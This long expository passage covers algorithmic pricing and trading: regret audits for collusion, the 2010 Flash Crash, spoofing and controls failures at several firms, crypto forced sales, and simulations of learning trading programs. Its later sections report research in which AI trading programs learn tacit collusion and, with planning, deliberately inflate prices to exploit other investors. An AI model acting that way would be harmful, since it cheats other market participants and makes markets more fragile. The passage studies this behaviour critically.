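A shop that sets a fixed markup and never looks for a better price could fail the audit without trying to influence anyone. Hartline and colleagues don't consider this a serious problem, because firms use pricing algorithms to make money and good ones are readily available. Their answer is reasonable for a large retailer, but less so for a small shop that uses a crude program to save time. Hartline and colleagues also want failure to be illegal in itself, without proof of harm. For a seller whose program merely learned badly, an order to replace it would be fairer than a heavy fine.

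The amount of data required is a bigger obstacle. For k possible prices, a highest price of P, a target regret of r, and a probability of at least m for every price the seller uses, the audit reaches a reliable verdict if the number of rounds is at least

2 × ln(2k²/α) × (kP/r)² × (1/m + 1)²

where α is the accepted chance of error. Take the easiest case of two prices, with a highest price of 1, a target of 0.05 and a 5 per cent chance of error. Random pricing can itself add up to k × m to a seller's regret. To keep that within the target, m can be no more than 0.025. The formula then gives about 27 million rounds. A shop that repriced every five minutes would need 260 years, while a seller that set a new price every second would need about ten months.

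The Q-learning simulation has the same problem. It ran for a million rounds with 19 prices, and the programs chose a price at random 1 per cent of the time. If they spread those choices evenly over the prices, the audit's margin for error would be about 150 in a market where no price exceeds 0.95. The simulated seller would then fail at any assumed cost, but so would a perfectly competitive seller with equally sparse data. Hartline and colleagues compared the estimated regret with a limit without including this margin. They acknowledge that the audit needs a lot of data and consider it better suited to online markets with very frequent sales. The formula covers the worst case, so a better method might need far fewer rounds.

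An audit might also conflict with laws that require pricing programs to be independent. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) prove in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* that programs without calibrated regret do better in some games than any fixed action could, because each program's past actions carry useful information about the others' actions. They argue that recent laws in California and New York, which are meant to suppress such information, may therefore work against competitive pricing.

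The conflict seems narrower than this suggests. The programs in the proof learn only from their own results, so they would not need the pooled data at issue in the rent and hotel cases. Neither state's law seems to cover separate programs of this kind. A regulator could ban the pooling of confidential data and still audit each seller's regret. The conflict would be real if a law forbade programs to learn anything about one another, since a program can do that from its own sales alone.

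## The Flash Crash of 2010, and two trading failures traced to one firm

Trading programs can do harm in minutes, much faster than pricing programs, which do it by keeping prices too high for months. The Flash Crash happened on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, was already down more than 300 points when it lost about 600 more in five minutes. It regained most of those 600 points within 20 minutes, and no news explained either move.

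The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash. Their staffs published joint findings on 30 September 2010. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* also lists preliminary findings from May 2010 and recommendations from February 2011.

### From 2:32 to 3:00 p.m.

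The crash began in E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. At that day's prices, one contract covered about $55,000 of shares. Prices had been falling since the morning because investors were worried about Greek government debt, and buyers were already scarce. The number of contracts that buyers were offering to take, across all prices, fell from about 100,000 at the start of the day to under 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation.

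At 2:32 p.m., the fund manager Waddell & Reed started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge against losses on shares it held. The program's target was to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the sale finished.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | Waddell & Reed's program starts selling |
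| 2:40 | Offers to buy are down to about 15,000 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders sell what they have bought; the futures price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | Fast traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses futures trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the futures price starts to recover |
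| 2:46 to 2:50 | Some individual shares trade at absurd prices |
| 2:51 | Waddell & Reed's program finishes |
| 3:00 | Most prices are close to normal again |

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. At about 2:41 they began reselling the contracts. Other high-frequency traders bought them and sold them again, which the joint report called a "hot-potato" effect.

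All this reselling counted as trading volume, so Waddell & Reed's program responded by selling faster. A simple model shows how powerful this loop can be. Let B be the volume that other traders would produce in a minute anyway, and suppose fast traders resell each of the program's contracts k times before somebody keeps it. Then

volume this minute = B + 0.09 × (1 + k) × volume last minute

Without any reselling, volume settles at 1.1 × B, and the program sells about 0.1 × B a minute. With five resales, volume and the program's rate of selling both double. With nine, volume reaches 10 × B and the program sells nine times as fast as it would without reselling. Above about ten, both grow until the program has nothing left to sell or the market runs out of buyers. As with the two booksellers, the outcome depends on a product of two numbers, and no single firm chose both. Waddell & Reed chose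 the 9 per cent, and the fast traders' behaviour determined k.

The real market was more complicated than this, but the speed of the sale is consistent with the explanation. Waddell & Reed had made a sale of similar size within the previous year, using several methods that took account of price and time as well as volume. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours that time, compared with about 20 minutes on 6 May.

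CME Group (2010), the exchange, disputed the importance of the sale, calling it a genuine hedge and noting that 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's volume and less than 9 per cent of the volume while the program was running. But that volume includes the same contracts passing repeatedly between fast traders, so it is a poor measure of how many buyers were willing to keep them. According to the joint report, investors who intended to hold their positions sold over 80,000 contracts net between 2:32 and 2:45, while investors on the other side bought only about 50,000. Waddell & Reed's program sold about 35,000 in that time, more than the gap of about 30,000. Another seller might have taken its place, but the program was clearly large relative to the demand from buyers who intended to hold.

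By 2:45, offers to buy had shrunk to about 1,000 contracts. According to a letter from the exchange that the SEC published, several traders sold 1,100 contracts in the last half-second before trading paused, and the index future lost 12.75 points, or about 1.2 per cent. The final 6 points of that fall took five thousandths of a second, on sales of about 400 contracts from stop orders. These are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, so each sale could set off more of them further down. The exchange's software, which is designed to detect such chains, stopped trading for five seconds so that buyers could return.

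### Why buyers disappeared

The futures pause did not protect individual shares, which trade on many exchanges. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, recount that the consulting firm Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded for almost $100,000 a share. These extreme prices came from stub quotes, which are placeholders posted by market makers, the firms that commit to quoting prices at which they will buy and sell. Market makers had to keep a quote in the market even when they did not want to trade, and a bid of one cent met that requirement.

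SEC staff interviewed the firms that had stopped trading. Many used automatic pauses of their own, which activated when prices moved too fast or when the firm reached a limit on its losses or holdings. Berman explains that the firms could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. Trading on faulty data was unsafe, and many firms did not want to trade even if the data were correct. Shares in the household-goods company Procter & Gamble were down 23 per cent in one minute and 36 per cent in the next. Berman notes that buyers across the entire market could not come up with $25 million to buy the shares at the 23 per cent discount.

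Each pause was sensible by itself, and a risk manager reviewing one firm would probably have praised it for having a limit and obeying it. But when many firms pause at once, the remaining sell orders find hardly any buyers, and prices fall further, which triggers more pauses. Berman compares this to a stadium where half the spectators stand and half sit, although everyone could see if they all did the same thing.

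### Competing explanations

The evidence that fast traders were to blame for the crash is mixed. In a 2017 paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade on 6 May and the three days before it, and found that fast traders did not change their pattern of trading when prices fell. An inspector who had studied these firms earlier in the week would have seen the same behaviour that passed contracts around so quickly during the crash. An earlier version of the paper, which the CFTC released in 2014, concluded that fast traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by reaching the available buyers before slower sellers could.

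In the share market, Berman reports that 17 fast-trading firms accounted for 40 to 50 per cent of the dollar volume that day, about their usual share. About half of their orders accepted other traders' offers instead of adding new ones, so they used about as much liquidity (the readiness of others to trade near the current price) as they supplied. In the 15 minutes before 2:45 they became net sellers, as did the market as a whole, and afterwards they traded much less. This is inconsistent with both the idea that they started the selling and their common defence that they steady the market.

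The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen put more weight on the links between markets. Menkveld (2017) explains that arbitrageurs normally buy in the market where a large seller is active and resell at once in other markets, which connects the seller to buyers everywhere. If the arbitrageurs withdraw, the seller meets only local buyers, and an order that the whole system could absorb becomes too large. One sign of such a break is the same asset trading at different prices in different markets. Yueshen's summary for INSEAD Knowledge reports that prices stopped matching across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares affected first were also the first to crash. The published paper, *The Flash Crash*, describes the evidence as "suggestive". A withdrawal of buyers could produce both the price differences and the crash, so the order of events doesn't prove that one led to the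 other.

Menkveld and Yueshen's explanation and the joint report can both be right if arbitrage worked in the early minutes and failed in the last ones. According to the report, arbitrageurs carried the fall from futures into shares by buying futures and selling shares. Menkveld and Yueshen's account also explains why the sale was so expensive for Waddell & Reed, which kept selling into a market with few buyers.

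Even the reason for the recovery is uncertain. The joint report credits the five-second pause. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that reports of trades in the largest S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labeled as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell which prices were old. But the labels appeared within moments of the pause, and Berman's interviewees mostly used direct data from the exchanges, which wasn't delayed in this way. Aldrich and colleagues call the idea preliminary.

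### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from a family home in west London. They accused Sarao of spoofing, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

Sarao's main program placed four to six very large sell orders, usually at least three or four price steps above the best price on offer. When the market moved, the program moved the orders with it, typically within half a second, so that nobody would take them. Other traders saw what looked like heavy selling and lowered their prices, so Sarao could buy cheaply. The CFTC's *Consent Order of Permanent Injunction, Civil Monetary Penalty, and Other Equitable Relief* (2016) counts 19,888 such orders, only 90 of which led to a trade. It also quotes emails in which Sarao told a programmer he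 wanted to "spoof [the market] down", which leaves no doubt about his intent.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing. The fraud count covered the whole scheme from 2009 to 2014, including 6 May 2010. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016) shows that the spoofing count concerned a single morning in March 2014. Congress first made spoofing a named offence in July 2010, two months after the crash.

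In the CFTC's civil case, Sarao admitted creating artificial prices on several days and contributing to an extreme imbalance between sell and buy orders on the day of the crash. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his layering program ran for more than four hours that day and accounted for 20 to 29 per cent of all offers to sell. The court order links the imbalance to a loss of liquidity, and links that loss and "other market events" to the crash. Sarao did not admit to causing the crash alone, and neither criminal count required prosecutors to prove that he had.

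The court banned Sarao from trading for life and ordered Sarao to hand over $12,871,587.26 in profits and pay a civil penalty of $25,743,174.52. The penalty is twice the profit, so it reflects Sarao's gains over several years rather than investors' losses on 6 May. Fortune (2016) reported that sentencing guidelines suggested 78 to 97 months in prison. But Sarao had already spent four months in a London jail and helped prosecutors find other market cheats. In January 2020 a judge imposed one year of home detention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

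There are good reasons to doubt that this conduct explains much of the crash. Sarao cancelled the layered orders at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. While the program was active, the futures price dropped by slightly more than one price step on average. Between 2:41 and 2:45, it fell more than 200 steps. Sarao had also used the program on 27 April and on 4 and 5 May without a crash, and switched it on more than 3,600 times in all.

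Aldrich and colleagues tested whether large orders placed far from the market price predict later price changes. They found almost no relationship, and considered it "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash. They add that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao's orders, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. They cannot rule out that some programs reacted to distant orders by leaving the market, because the code of those programs is not public. If some did, Sarao's orders could have made the market thinner before 2:40, and this is the most plausible form of the government's case.

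Sarao therefore deserved punishment for spoofing, but punishing him does not settle who should answer for the crash. The ban on spoofing is a good rule of conduct, but even if every trader had obeyed it, the volume loop and the simultaneous pauses would probably have remained.

### The firms that nobody sanctioned

About 250 firms traded E-minis between 2 and 3 p.m., according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. Regulators did not sanction Waddell & Reed for the sale, the fast traders for reselling the contracts, or the market makers for pulling out. According to the joint report's account, they contributed far more to the crash than Sarao did. Sarao was held accountable for the crash because he had done something wrong that day, while the others did not intend to mislead anyone and broke no clear rule.

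Waddell & Reed comes closest to having been careless. Berman says the order went through much faster than anyone might have expected because the program had no limit on price or time. A rule requiring such a limit would have been easy to follow. If the program had stopped whenever the price fell 2 per cent in five minutes, it would have stopped selling before the worst of the crash. But in 2010 a seller of futures could reasonably assume that a target of 9 per cent of volume was the cautious choice, because it ties sales to market activity. The assumption fails only when the volume comes from traders repeatedly reselling the seller's own contracts, a risk that sellers today have been warned about.

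A limit on large sellers would not prevent every flash crash. On 15 October 2014, prices of US government bonds rose sharply and fell back within 12 minutes. Five US agencies studied the episode and found no single cause and no buyer or seller comparable to Waddell & Reed.

### Rules placed on the market

Regulators and exchanges responded mainly with market-wide rules. These are simple outcome standards because they apply when a price moves too far, regardless of who moved it or why.

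In June 2010, the exchanges introduced circuit breakers that halted trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* describes the scheme as a six-month trial, and the SEC soon extended it to more shares and some funds. The halts solve the stadium problem because everyone stops and restarts together, and they give firms time to check their data. However, a single mistaken trade could halt trading in a healthy share.

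Price bands, known as "limit up-limit down", replaced the single-share halts from April 2013. They forbid trades outside a range around the average price of the previous five minutes. For most large companies' shares the range is 5 per cent either way, and wider near the close. If the price stays at the edge of the range for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. Under these rules, Accenture could not have gone from about $40 to one cent, because no trade below about $38 would have been possible until the average had come down, and a pause would have come first. In November 2010 the SEC had also banned stub quotes by requiring market makers to keep their quotes reasonably close to the market price.

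The rules for halting the whole market changed too. In 2010, a halt required a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, and after 2:30 p.m. a fall of that size no longer triggered one. Since 2013, all share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent, and again if it falls by 13 per cent, except late in the day. A fall of 20 per cent closes the market. The index was down 8.6 per cent at its lowest point in the Flash Crash, so the new rule would have stopped trading.

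Exchanges also cancelled nearly 21,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from the 2:40 price, a threshold they chose afterwards. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15.90 got it back, but someone who had sold at $16.10 did not. Cancelling a trade compensates the seller without a finding of fault, and the buyer loses the bargain despite having done nothing wrong. But a threshold that nobody knows in advance discourages people from buying when prices are falling, which is when buyers are most needed. A trader who buys at a deep discount and resells as prices recover may have the purchase cancelled but not the resale. New rules in September 2010 set most thresholds in advance.

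SEC staff needed about three months to assemble the share-trading data for a few minutes of one afternoon. Berman argued for a consolidated audit trail, a single record of every order on every exchange. The SEC required one in 2012, but brokers did not start reporting to it until 2020.

### Whether the halts work

The most serious test of the price bands came on the morning of 24 August 2015, when worries about China's economy led to heavy selling at the opening. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds. Most of the halts were in funds. An exchange-traded fund owns a basket of shares and trades like a share. Arbitrageurs keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. That morning, many of the shares in the baskets had not started trading or were halted, so nobody could calculate the baskets'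 value. Some funds fell much further than the shares they held. Trading in the funds then paused, restarted with few orders, and paused again.

Each band worked as designed, and no large company traded at a penny. But each band applied to only one security, while the arbitrage that keeps related prices consistent involves many. The halts therefore interfered with one another, a smaller version of the problem they were meant to solve. Exchanges have since changed how trading restarts after a pause. When buyers and sellers are far apart on price, the reopening auction now waits longer and allows a wider range of prices.

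China fared worse in January 2016 with a new rule that paused the market for 15 minutes after a 5 per cent fall and closed it for the day after a 7 per cent fall. On 7 January, the market hit the second limit within about a minute of reopening from the first pause, because investors who feared being locked in rushed to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect, and it is most likely when the two limits are close together. The authorities dropped the rule after four days. The American limits are 6 and 7 percentage points apart, and none of the market-wide halts on four days in March 2020 was followed by a second halt that day. That is mildly reassuring, but nobody knows how those days would have gone without the halts.

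A circuit breaker also cannot distinguish a feedback loop from news. On 9 April 2025, share prices jumped when the US government announced a pause in its new tariffs. Interactive Brokers reports that CME's system for slowing fast price moves was activated several times in share-index futures. Investors had good reason to pay more, and the trading pauses only delayed them. The delays did little harm because they were short, which is the main argument for preferring brief halts to long ones.

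### Knight Capital and Citigroup

Some trading disasters can be explained without a theory of how agents interact. On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital installed new software for handling small investors' orders. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, a technician copied it to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still held an old program that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new software reused the signal that switched that program on.

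The old program was supposed to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares to fill a customer's order. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that kept count, and it never retested the program. So when 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, the program kept sending orders to the market even after the customers' orders were filled. In 45 minutes Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It lost over $460 million and within days needed rescue money from other firms.

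The failure had many causes, all inside Knight. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. When the trouble started, staff wrongly guessed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven correctly updated servers, which activated the old program there too.

Knight was also the first firm penalised under the US market access rule, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed a preset credit or capital limit or look like mistakes. The broker must also review those controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year. Knight had limits on some of its accounts but had not connected them to the system that sent the orders. It paid a fine of $12 million, less than 3 per cent of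 what it had already lost.

Citigroup's failure on 2 May 2022 began when a trader in London, who wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million, mistakenly entered 58 million in the field for the number of units. Each unit was worth about $7,650, so the order came to $444 billion. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the other $189 billion went to a program that sells large orders in small pieces. The trader had been able to dismiss 711 warnings at once, though only the first 18 were visible in the pop-up window without scrolling.

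The program sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the order. It was a public holiday in Britain, so there were fewer buyers than usual, and Sweden's main share index briefly fell by about 8 per cent. Citigroup lost $48 million.

| | Knight Capital, 2012 | Citigroup, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Old code left on one of eight servers | Value typed in as a number of units |
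| Loss to the firm | Over $460 million | $48 million |
| Rules breached | US market access rule | UK rules on care, controls and algorithmic trading; German rules on algorithmic trading |
| Fines | $12 million | £61.6 million in the UK; €12.975 million in Germany |

EU law has required such controls since January 2018, and Britain kept the rules when it left the EU. A firm that trades by algorithm must test its programs, set maximum order sizes and values, monitor trading as it happens, and be able to cancel all open orders at once. A hard limit on the value of a basket would have blocked Citigroup's entire order.

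The three questions are easy to answer for both firms. In each case, one firm's mistake caused the outcome, the firm answered for it under an existing rule, and obeying that rule would have prevented it. An examiner could have found either fault without looking at any other trader, but part of the damage depended on others. Citigroup's $1.4 billion was small compared with the value of the shares that fell, and other investors' stop orders and programs probably added to the selling. The regulators did not have to work out how much, because failing to have the required controls is an offence whatever happens afterwards.

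The same rules would have done little about Waddell & Reed. The market access rule targets orders that are mistaken or that a firm cannot afford, and Waddell & Reed meant to sell 75,000 contracts. The EU's broader wording requires firms to prevent their systems from functioning in a way that could contribute to a disorderly market, and to check that their programs still work under stress. A European regulator could argue that a program with no price limit breaches that duty. But this argument is easier to make in hindsight than it would have been on the morning of 6 May, and it requires the firm to predict how other firms' programs will respond.

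To keep buyers in the market, EU law also requires a firm whose program acts as a market maker to sign an agreement with the exchange to quote prices for a set part of the day. The duty lapses in exceptional circumstances, including the kind of extreme volatility that made it seem necessary. Lawmakers had little choice about this exception, because a firm that had to keep buying through a crash could go bankrupt.

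### Forced sales in crypto markets, October 2025

On crypto exchanges, the operator itself runs the most important program, which sells customers' positions to protect the exchange from losses. Many customers trade with borrowed money. A customer who puts up $10 to hold $100 of bitcoin loses the whole deposit if the price falls 10 per cent, so the program sells the position shortly before that point. The sale pushes the price down a little, which can trigger forced sales of other customers' positions. If every $100 of forced sales leads to another $50, an initial $100 grows to a total of $200. If it leads to another $90, the total is $1,000. Nobody sets this ratio, which depends on how much customers have borrowed and how many buyers there are.

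On 10 October 2025, President Trump threatened China with an additional 100 per cent tariff, and crypto prices began to fall. Over the next 24 hours, exchanges closed more than $19 billion of positions held by about 1.6 million traders, according to the data firm CoinGlass. That was the largest such total on record. Bitcoin fell from about $122,000 to below $105,000, and many smaller coins briefly lost more than half their value. Some exchanges ran out of buyers and closed customers' profitable positions, a last resort known as auto-deleveraging.

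Some prices fell further than the news explains, partly because of a design choice at Binance, the largest exchange. Customers could use a digital dollar called USDe as their deposit, and Binance valued it at the price on its own market. That price dropped to about 65 cents while USDe stayed close to a dollar elsewhere. Customers who had borrowed cautiously then appeared to have too little money behind their positions, so the software sold those positions.

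Binance paid about $283 million to customers affected by the mispricing of USDe and two similar tokens, and changed how it values them. It maintained that the wider market had caused the crash itself. No court had ordered the payment, which did not cover customers who lost money only because bitcoin fell. Binance's distinction between losses from its own valuation rule and losses from the market is reasonable, but it is hard to apply exactly because the sales triggered by the bad valuations lowered prices for everyone else.

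Rules for each customer would have helped only if they limited borrowing so strictly that few forced sales could occur. The operator could do much more, because it sets the borrowing limits, chooses the price that triggers a sale and decides how quickly its software sells. It can also see all its customers' positions, so it could estimate in advance how many forced sales a 10 per cent fall would cause. Waddell & Reed could not have made such an estimate in 2010, because it saw only its own order. But crypto exchanges compete partly by offering generous borrowing, and no common circuit breaker covers them. An exchange that paused trading alone would leave its customers unable to trade while prices kept moving elsewhere.

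## Trading programs that learn to hold back or to move prices

The programs in the Flash Crash followed rules that people had written. Some trading firms now use programs that learn by trial and error, and the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that works this way. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated trading among such programs. The programs traded less on what they knew than competing traders would, and they earned more by doing so. In some simulated markets, they did this without reacting to each other.

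### What informed traders gain by trading less

In each round, participants trade an asset that pays out at the end of the round and then expires. Two speculators know exactly what it will pay. Noise traders buy or sell for unrelated reasons, such as needing cash, so their total order is random. Information-insensitive investors ignore news, buying when the price is below the asset's usual value and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price after seeing the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, but not who ordered what.

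The more the speculators buy, the closer the price moves to the true value and the less they earn per unit. In the main setting, each unit bought raises the price by about 0.002. Suppose the asset is worth 1.00 more than usual and the noise traders happen to do nothing. The model's formulas give these results:

| Situation | Units bought | Rise in price | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each speculator, if both compete | 167 | 0.67 | 56 |
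| Each speculator, if they act as a cartel | 125 | 0.50 | 63 |
| One breaks ranks: that speculator | 188 | 0.63 | 70 |
| One breaks ranks: the other | 125 | 0.63 | 47 |

The incentives resemble those of sellers tempted to undercut a high price, but there is less to gain from colluding. Two speculators in a perfect cartel earn only 12.5 per cent more than two who compete, whereas the monopoly profit in the original pricing experiment was about 50 per cent above the competitive profit.

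Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs, which choose among 15 order sizes. Each program sees the asset's current value and the value and price from the previous round. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting and stopped a session when neither program had changed its strategy for a million rounds. Sessions lasted between 20 million and 50 billion rounds.

### Reacting to a large price move

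When there are many insensitive investors and little noise, the last price shows fairly accurately how aggressively the other speculator traded. In such markets, the programs learned a price-trigger strategy. They placed modest orders if the last price had moved only moderately with the news, and larger orders if it had moved a lot. The collusion index Δ was about 0.75, and profits were about 10 per cent above the competitive level.

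The programs could learn to hold back without reasoning about each other. While both were still choosing mostly at random, large orders looked best. As random choices became rarer, both placed large orders at once, which lowered their profits and the estimated value of large orders. Eventually, modest orders looked better whenever the previous price move had been moderate. Two modest orders produce another moderate move, so the programs kept placing modest orders. After a large move, a large order was still the better choice.

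To test for punishment, Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more aggressively for one round. In the next round, both programs traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The researchers also disturbed the price with artificial noise orders. An order equal to 0.25 per cent of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on average, while orders of 2.5, 11.5 and 15 per cent all drew responses of similar size. A price trigger should produce this kind of threshold.

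Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs had also seemed to punish rivals, until Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found much more profitable strategies that the punishment did not deter. Dou and colleagues checked that small changes in strategy did not raise profits, which leaves open whether a larger change would. Their best evidence is that Δ fell to zero when they removed the last price from the programs' memory.

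### Learning from bad luck

With more noise, a speculator can infer little from the price about what the other did, so a price trigger stops working. But profits stayed high because the programs learned to avoid large orders.

Large orders bring both the worst losses and the best gains when noise traders move the price. Suppose noise traders buy 200 units in the example above and push the price up by another 0.40. A speculator that bought 167 units now loses 11 instead of earning 56. In a market where both speculators bought 125 units, each still earns 13. If the noise traders sell 200 units instead, the speculator that bought 167 earns 122, and those that bought 125 earn 113 each.

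The learning rule corrects for good luck more reliably than for bad luck. After an unlucky heavy loss, the program lowers its estimate of the large order's profit and stops placing that order, so it rarely gets the results that would raise the estimate again. After a lucky gain, it repeats the order until ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Over time, it abandons large orders that would have been profitable on average. Dou and colleagues call this "over-pruning" and nickname it "artificial stupidity", in contrast to the "artificial intelligence" of the price trigger.

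The programs tried each order size about 1.3 million times through random choices alone, so more experimentation is unlikely to help much. Part of the problem is that they give each new result a weight of 1 per cent, so the last hundred tries make up most of an estimate and luck never fully averages out. A smaller weight would help but would slow learning, and the high profits persisted across a broad range of settings.

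| Market | How profits stay high | Profit per speculator | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many insensitive investors, little noise | Price trigger | 54 | Insensitive investors, 108 |
| Many insensitive investors, much noise | Over-pruning | 54 | Insensitive investors, 88; noise traders, 20 |
| Few insensitive investors | Over-pruning | 0.54 | Noise traders, 1.08 |

When there are few insensitive investors, the market maker sets the price close to its best guess of the asset's value. The speculators can then profit only by hiding their orders among those of the noise traders, so the price reveals little about a rival even when noise trading is light.

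Most of the losses in the table are the ordinary cost of trading against someone better informed. By the model's formulas, two competing speculators would have taken about 98 of the 108 in the first row. Collusion also makes prices less informative. At a Δ of 0.75, the price reflects about 58 per cent of the news, compared with 67 per cent under competition. Dou and colleagues found that liquidity fell as collusion rose, whichever mechanism produced the collusion. Goldstein told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, that such effects reach beyond traders because firms rely on financial markets to raise capital.

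Programs that act as market makers, not just speculators, may learn to compete less. *Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (2024) describes work by Cont and Xiong in which competing market makers learned by trial and error to set wider gaps between their buying and selling prices than competition would produce.

### Why a test for coordination fails

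An investigator who suspected two over-pruning programs of colluding would find no messages or agreement between them. Forcing one program to trade more aggressively would not reveal collusion either. When Dou and colleagues did this in a noisy market, the other program lost money that round and carried on as before. Changing how much the programs valued future profit also made almost no difference, although a scheme of reward and punishment depends on programs valuing future profit. Each program looks cautious, and a human risk manager might well approve of its behavior.

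The audit by Hartline and colleagues measures the profit that a program misses, so it would not need to find coordination. At a Δ of 0.75, a speculator could raise its profit by about 3 per cent by trading more aggressively if its rival did not change its strategy. In the noisy market, luck typically moves the profit on one trade by about 15 times that amount. An auditor would therefore need a few thousand comparable rounds to detect the missed profit, which a fast trading program could supply.

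The remedy would be awkward, though, because the authority would have to tell a firm to place larger and riskier orders, when financial supervisors usually worry about orders that are too large and risky. A firm that really did dislike risk would trade in much the same way as this one without being accused of wrongdoing.

Rules for each program would affect the two markets differently. Forbidding the use of past prices would have removed the price trigger in the quiet market. In the noisy market, the programs already ignored past prices, and Dou and colleagues warn that limits on memory or complexity could make over-pruning worse. More speculators lowered Δ in both markets, which suggests that letting more speculators enter is a safer remedy than redesigning the programs.

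Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion", which normally means a secret agreement, and asked how there could be wrongdoing without intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, as traders earning profits above the competitive level when each could gain in the short run by deviating at the others' expense. Brown's objection is a good reason not to blame the owners of over-pruning programs, but it doesn't show that the market is working well, since prices are less accurate than they would be under competition.

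### Programs that plan ahead

Q-learning programs react to the current situation. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes speculators with an added planning module that anticipates how today's trades will change later prices. These programs learned to move prices on purpose instead of holding back, in the sense that moving prices was part of the plan their training rewarded.

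The speculators target investors who buy because prices are rising and sell because they are falling. They buy heavily at the same time, which raises the price and attracts these trend-followers, and then sell to them at the inflated price. The scheme also works in reverse, with a price that is too low. Arbitrageurs, who would normally correct a wrong price, have limited funds in the model.

Such a scheme is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion because each program earns more by selling first. Suppose two programs bought a share at $100, trend-followers have pushed the price to $120, and each program's sale will lower it by $10. If both sell together, they get $110 on average. A program that sells just before the other gets about $115 and leaves the other with $105. Threats are also weak, because the others have little way to punish a program that sells so early that no large bubble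 forms.

According to Dou, the programs overcame both problems with more elaborate price triggers, again without communicating. When trend-following was strong, they settled on strategies that created bubbles and made the market much more fragile. Goldstein's (2026) presentation to a European Central Bank forum showed prices rising as the programs bought in tandem, then dropping in a crash-like reversal as they sold. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes this as manipulation of the trend-followers.

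Goldstein argues that simulation suits this subject better than laboratory experiments suit human behaviour, because the programs under study are algorithms. That is a fair point about the traders but not about the market around them, since researchers chose how strongly investors chase prices and how much money arbitrageurs have. Real trend-followers who kept losing to such programs might stop, and real firms might use quite different programs. The nature of the asset in the 2025 model also never changes, so the programs can practise on the same problem for billions of rounds. At a thousand trades a second, 50 billion rounds would take about 19 months, though firms can train programs in simulation first.

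Goldstein acknowledges that data from real markets are hard to get and that human traders have an advantage over AI in many cases in early theoretical work. The planning results are therefore a reason to test such programs before use, but they give no estimate of how often bubbles of this kind would occur.

### Many firms with similar models

The programs in these simulations learned separately, but trading systems that firms build on the same commercial model might make the same mistakes from the start. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that this matters because markets can produce good prices from traders who are individually poor judges only if the traders' errors are independent.

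If 100 traders make independent errors of similar size, the error in their average judgment is a tenth of one trader's. If the correlation between any two traders' errors is 0.5, the error in their average judgment is 71 per cent of one trader's, and adding thousands more traders barely lowers it.

Similar trading models caused trouble before the current generation of AI. In August 2007, several funds that picked shares by computer lost large sums within days. The funds had built their models separately, but from similar data and ideas. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo inferred that one or more funds had sold in a hurry, which lowered the prices of shares the others also held and led them to sell too.

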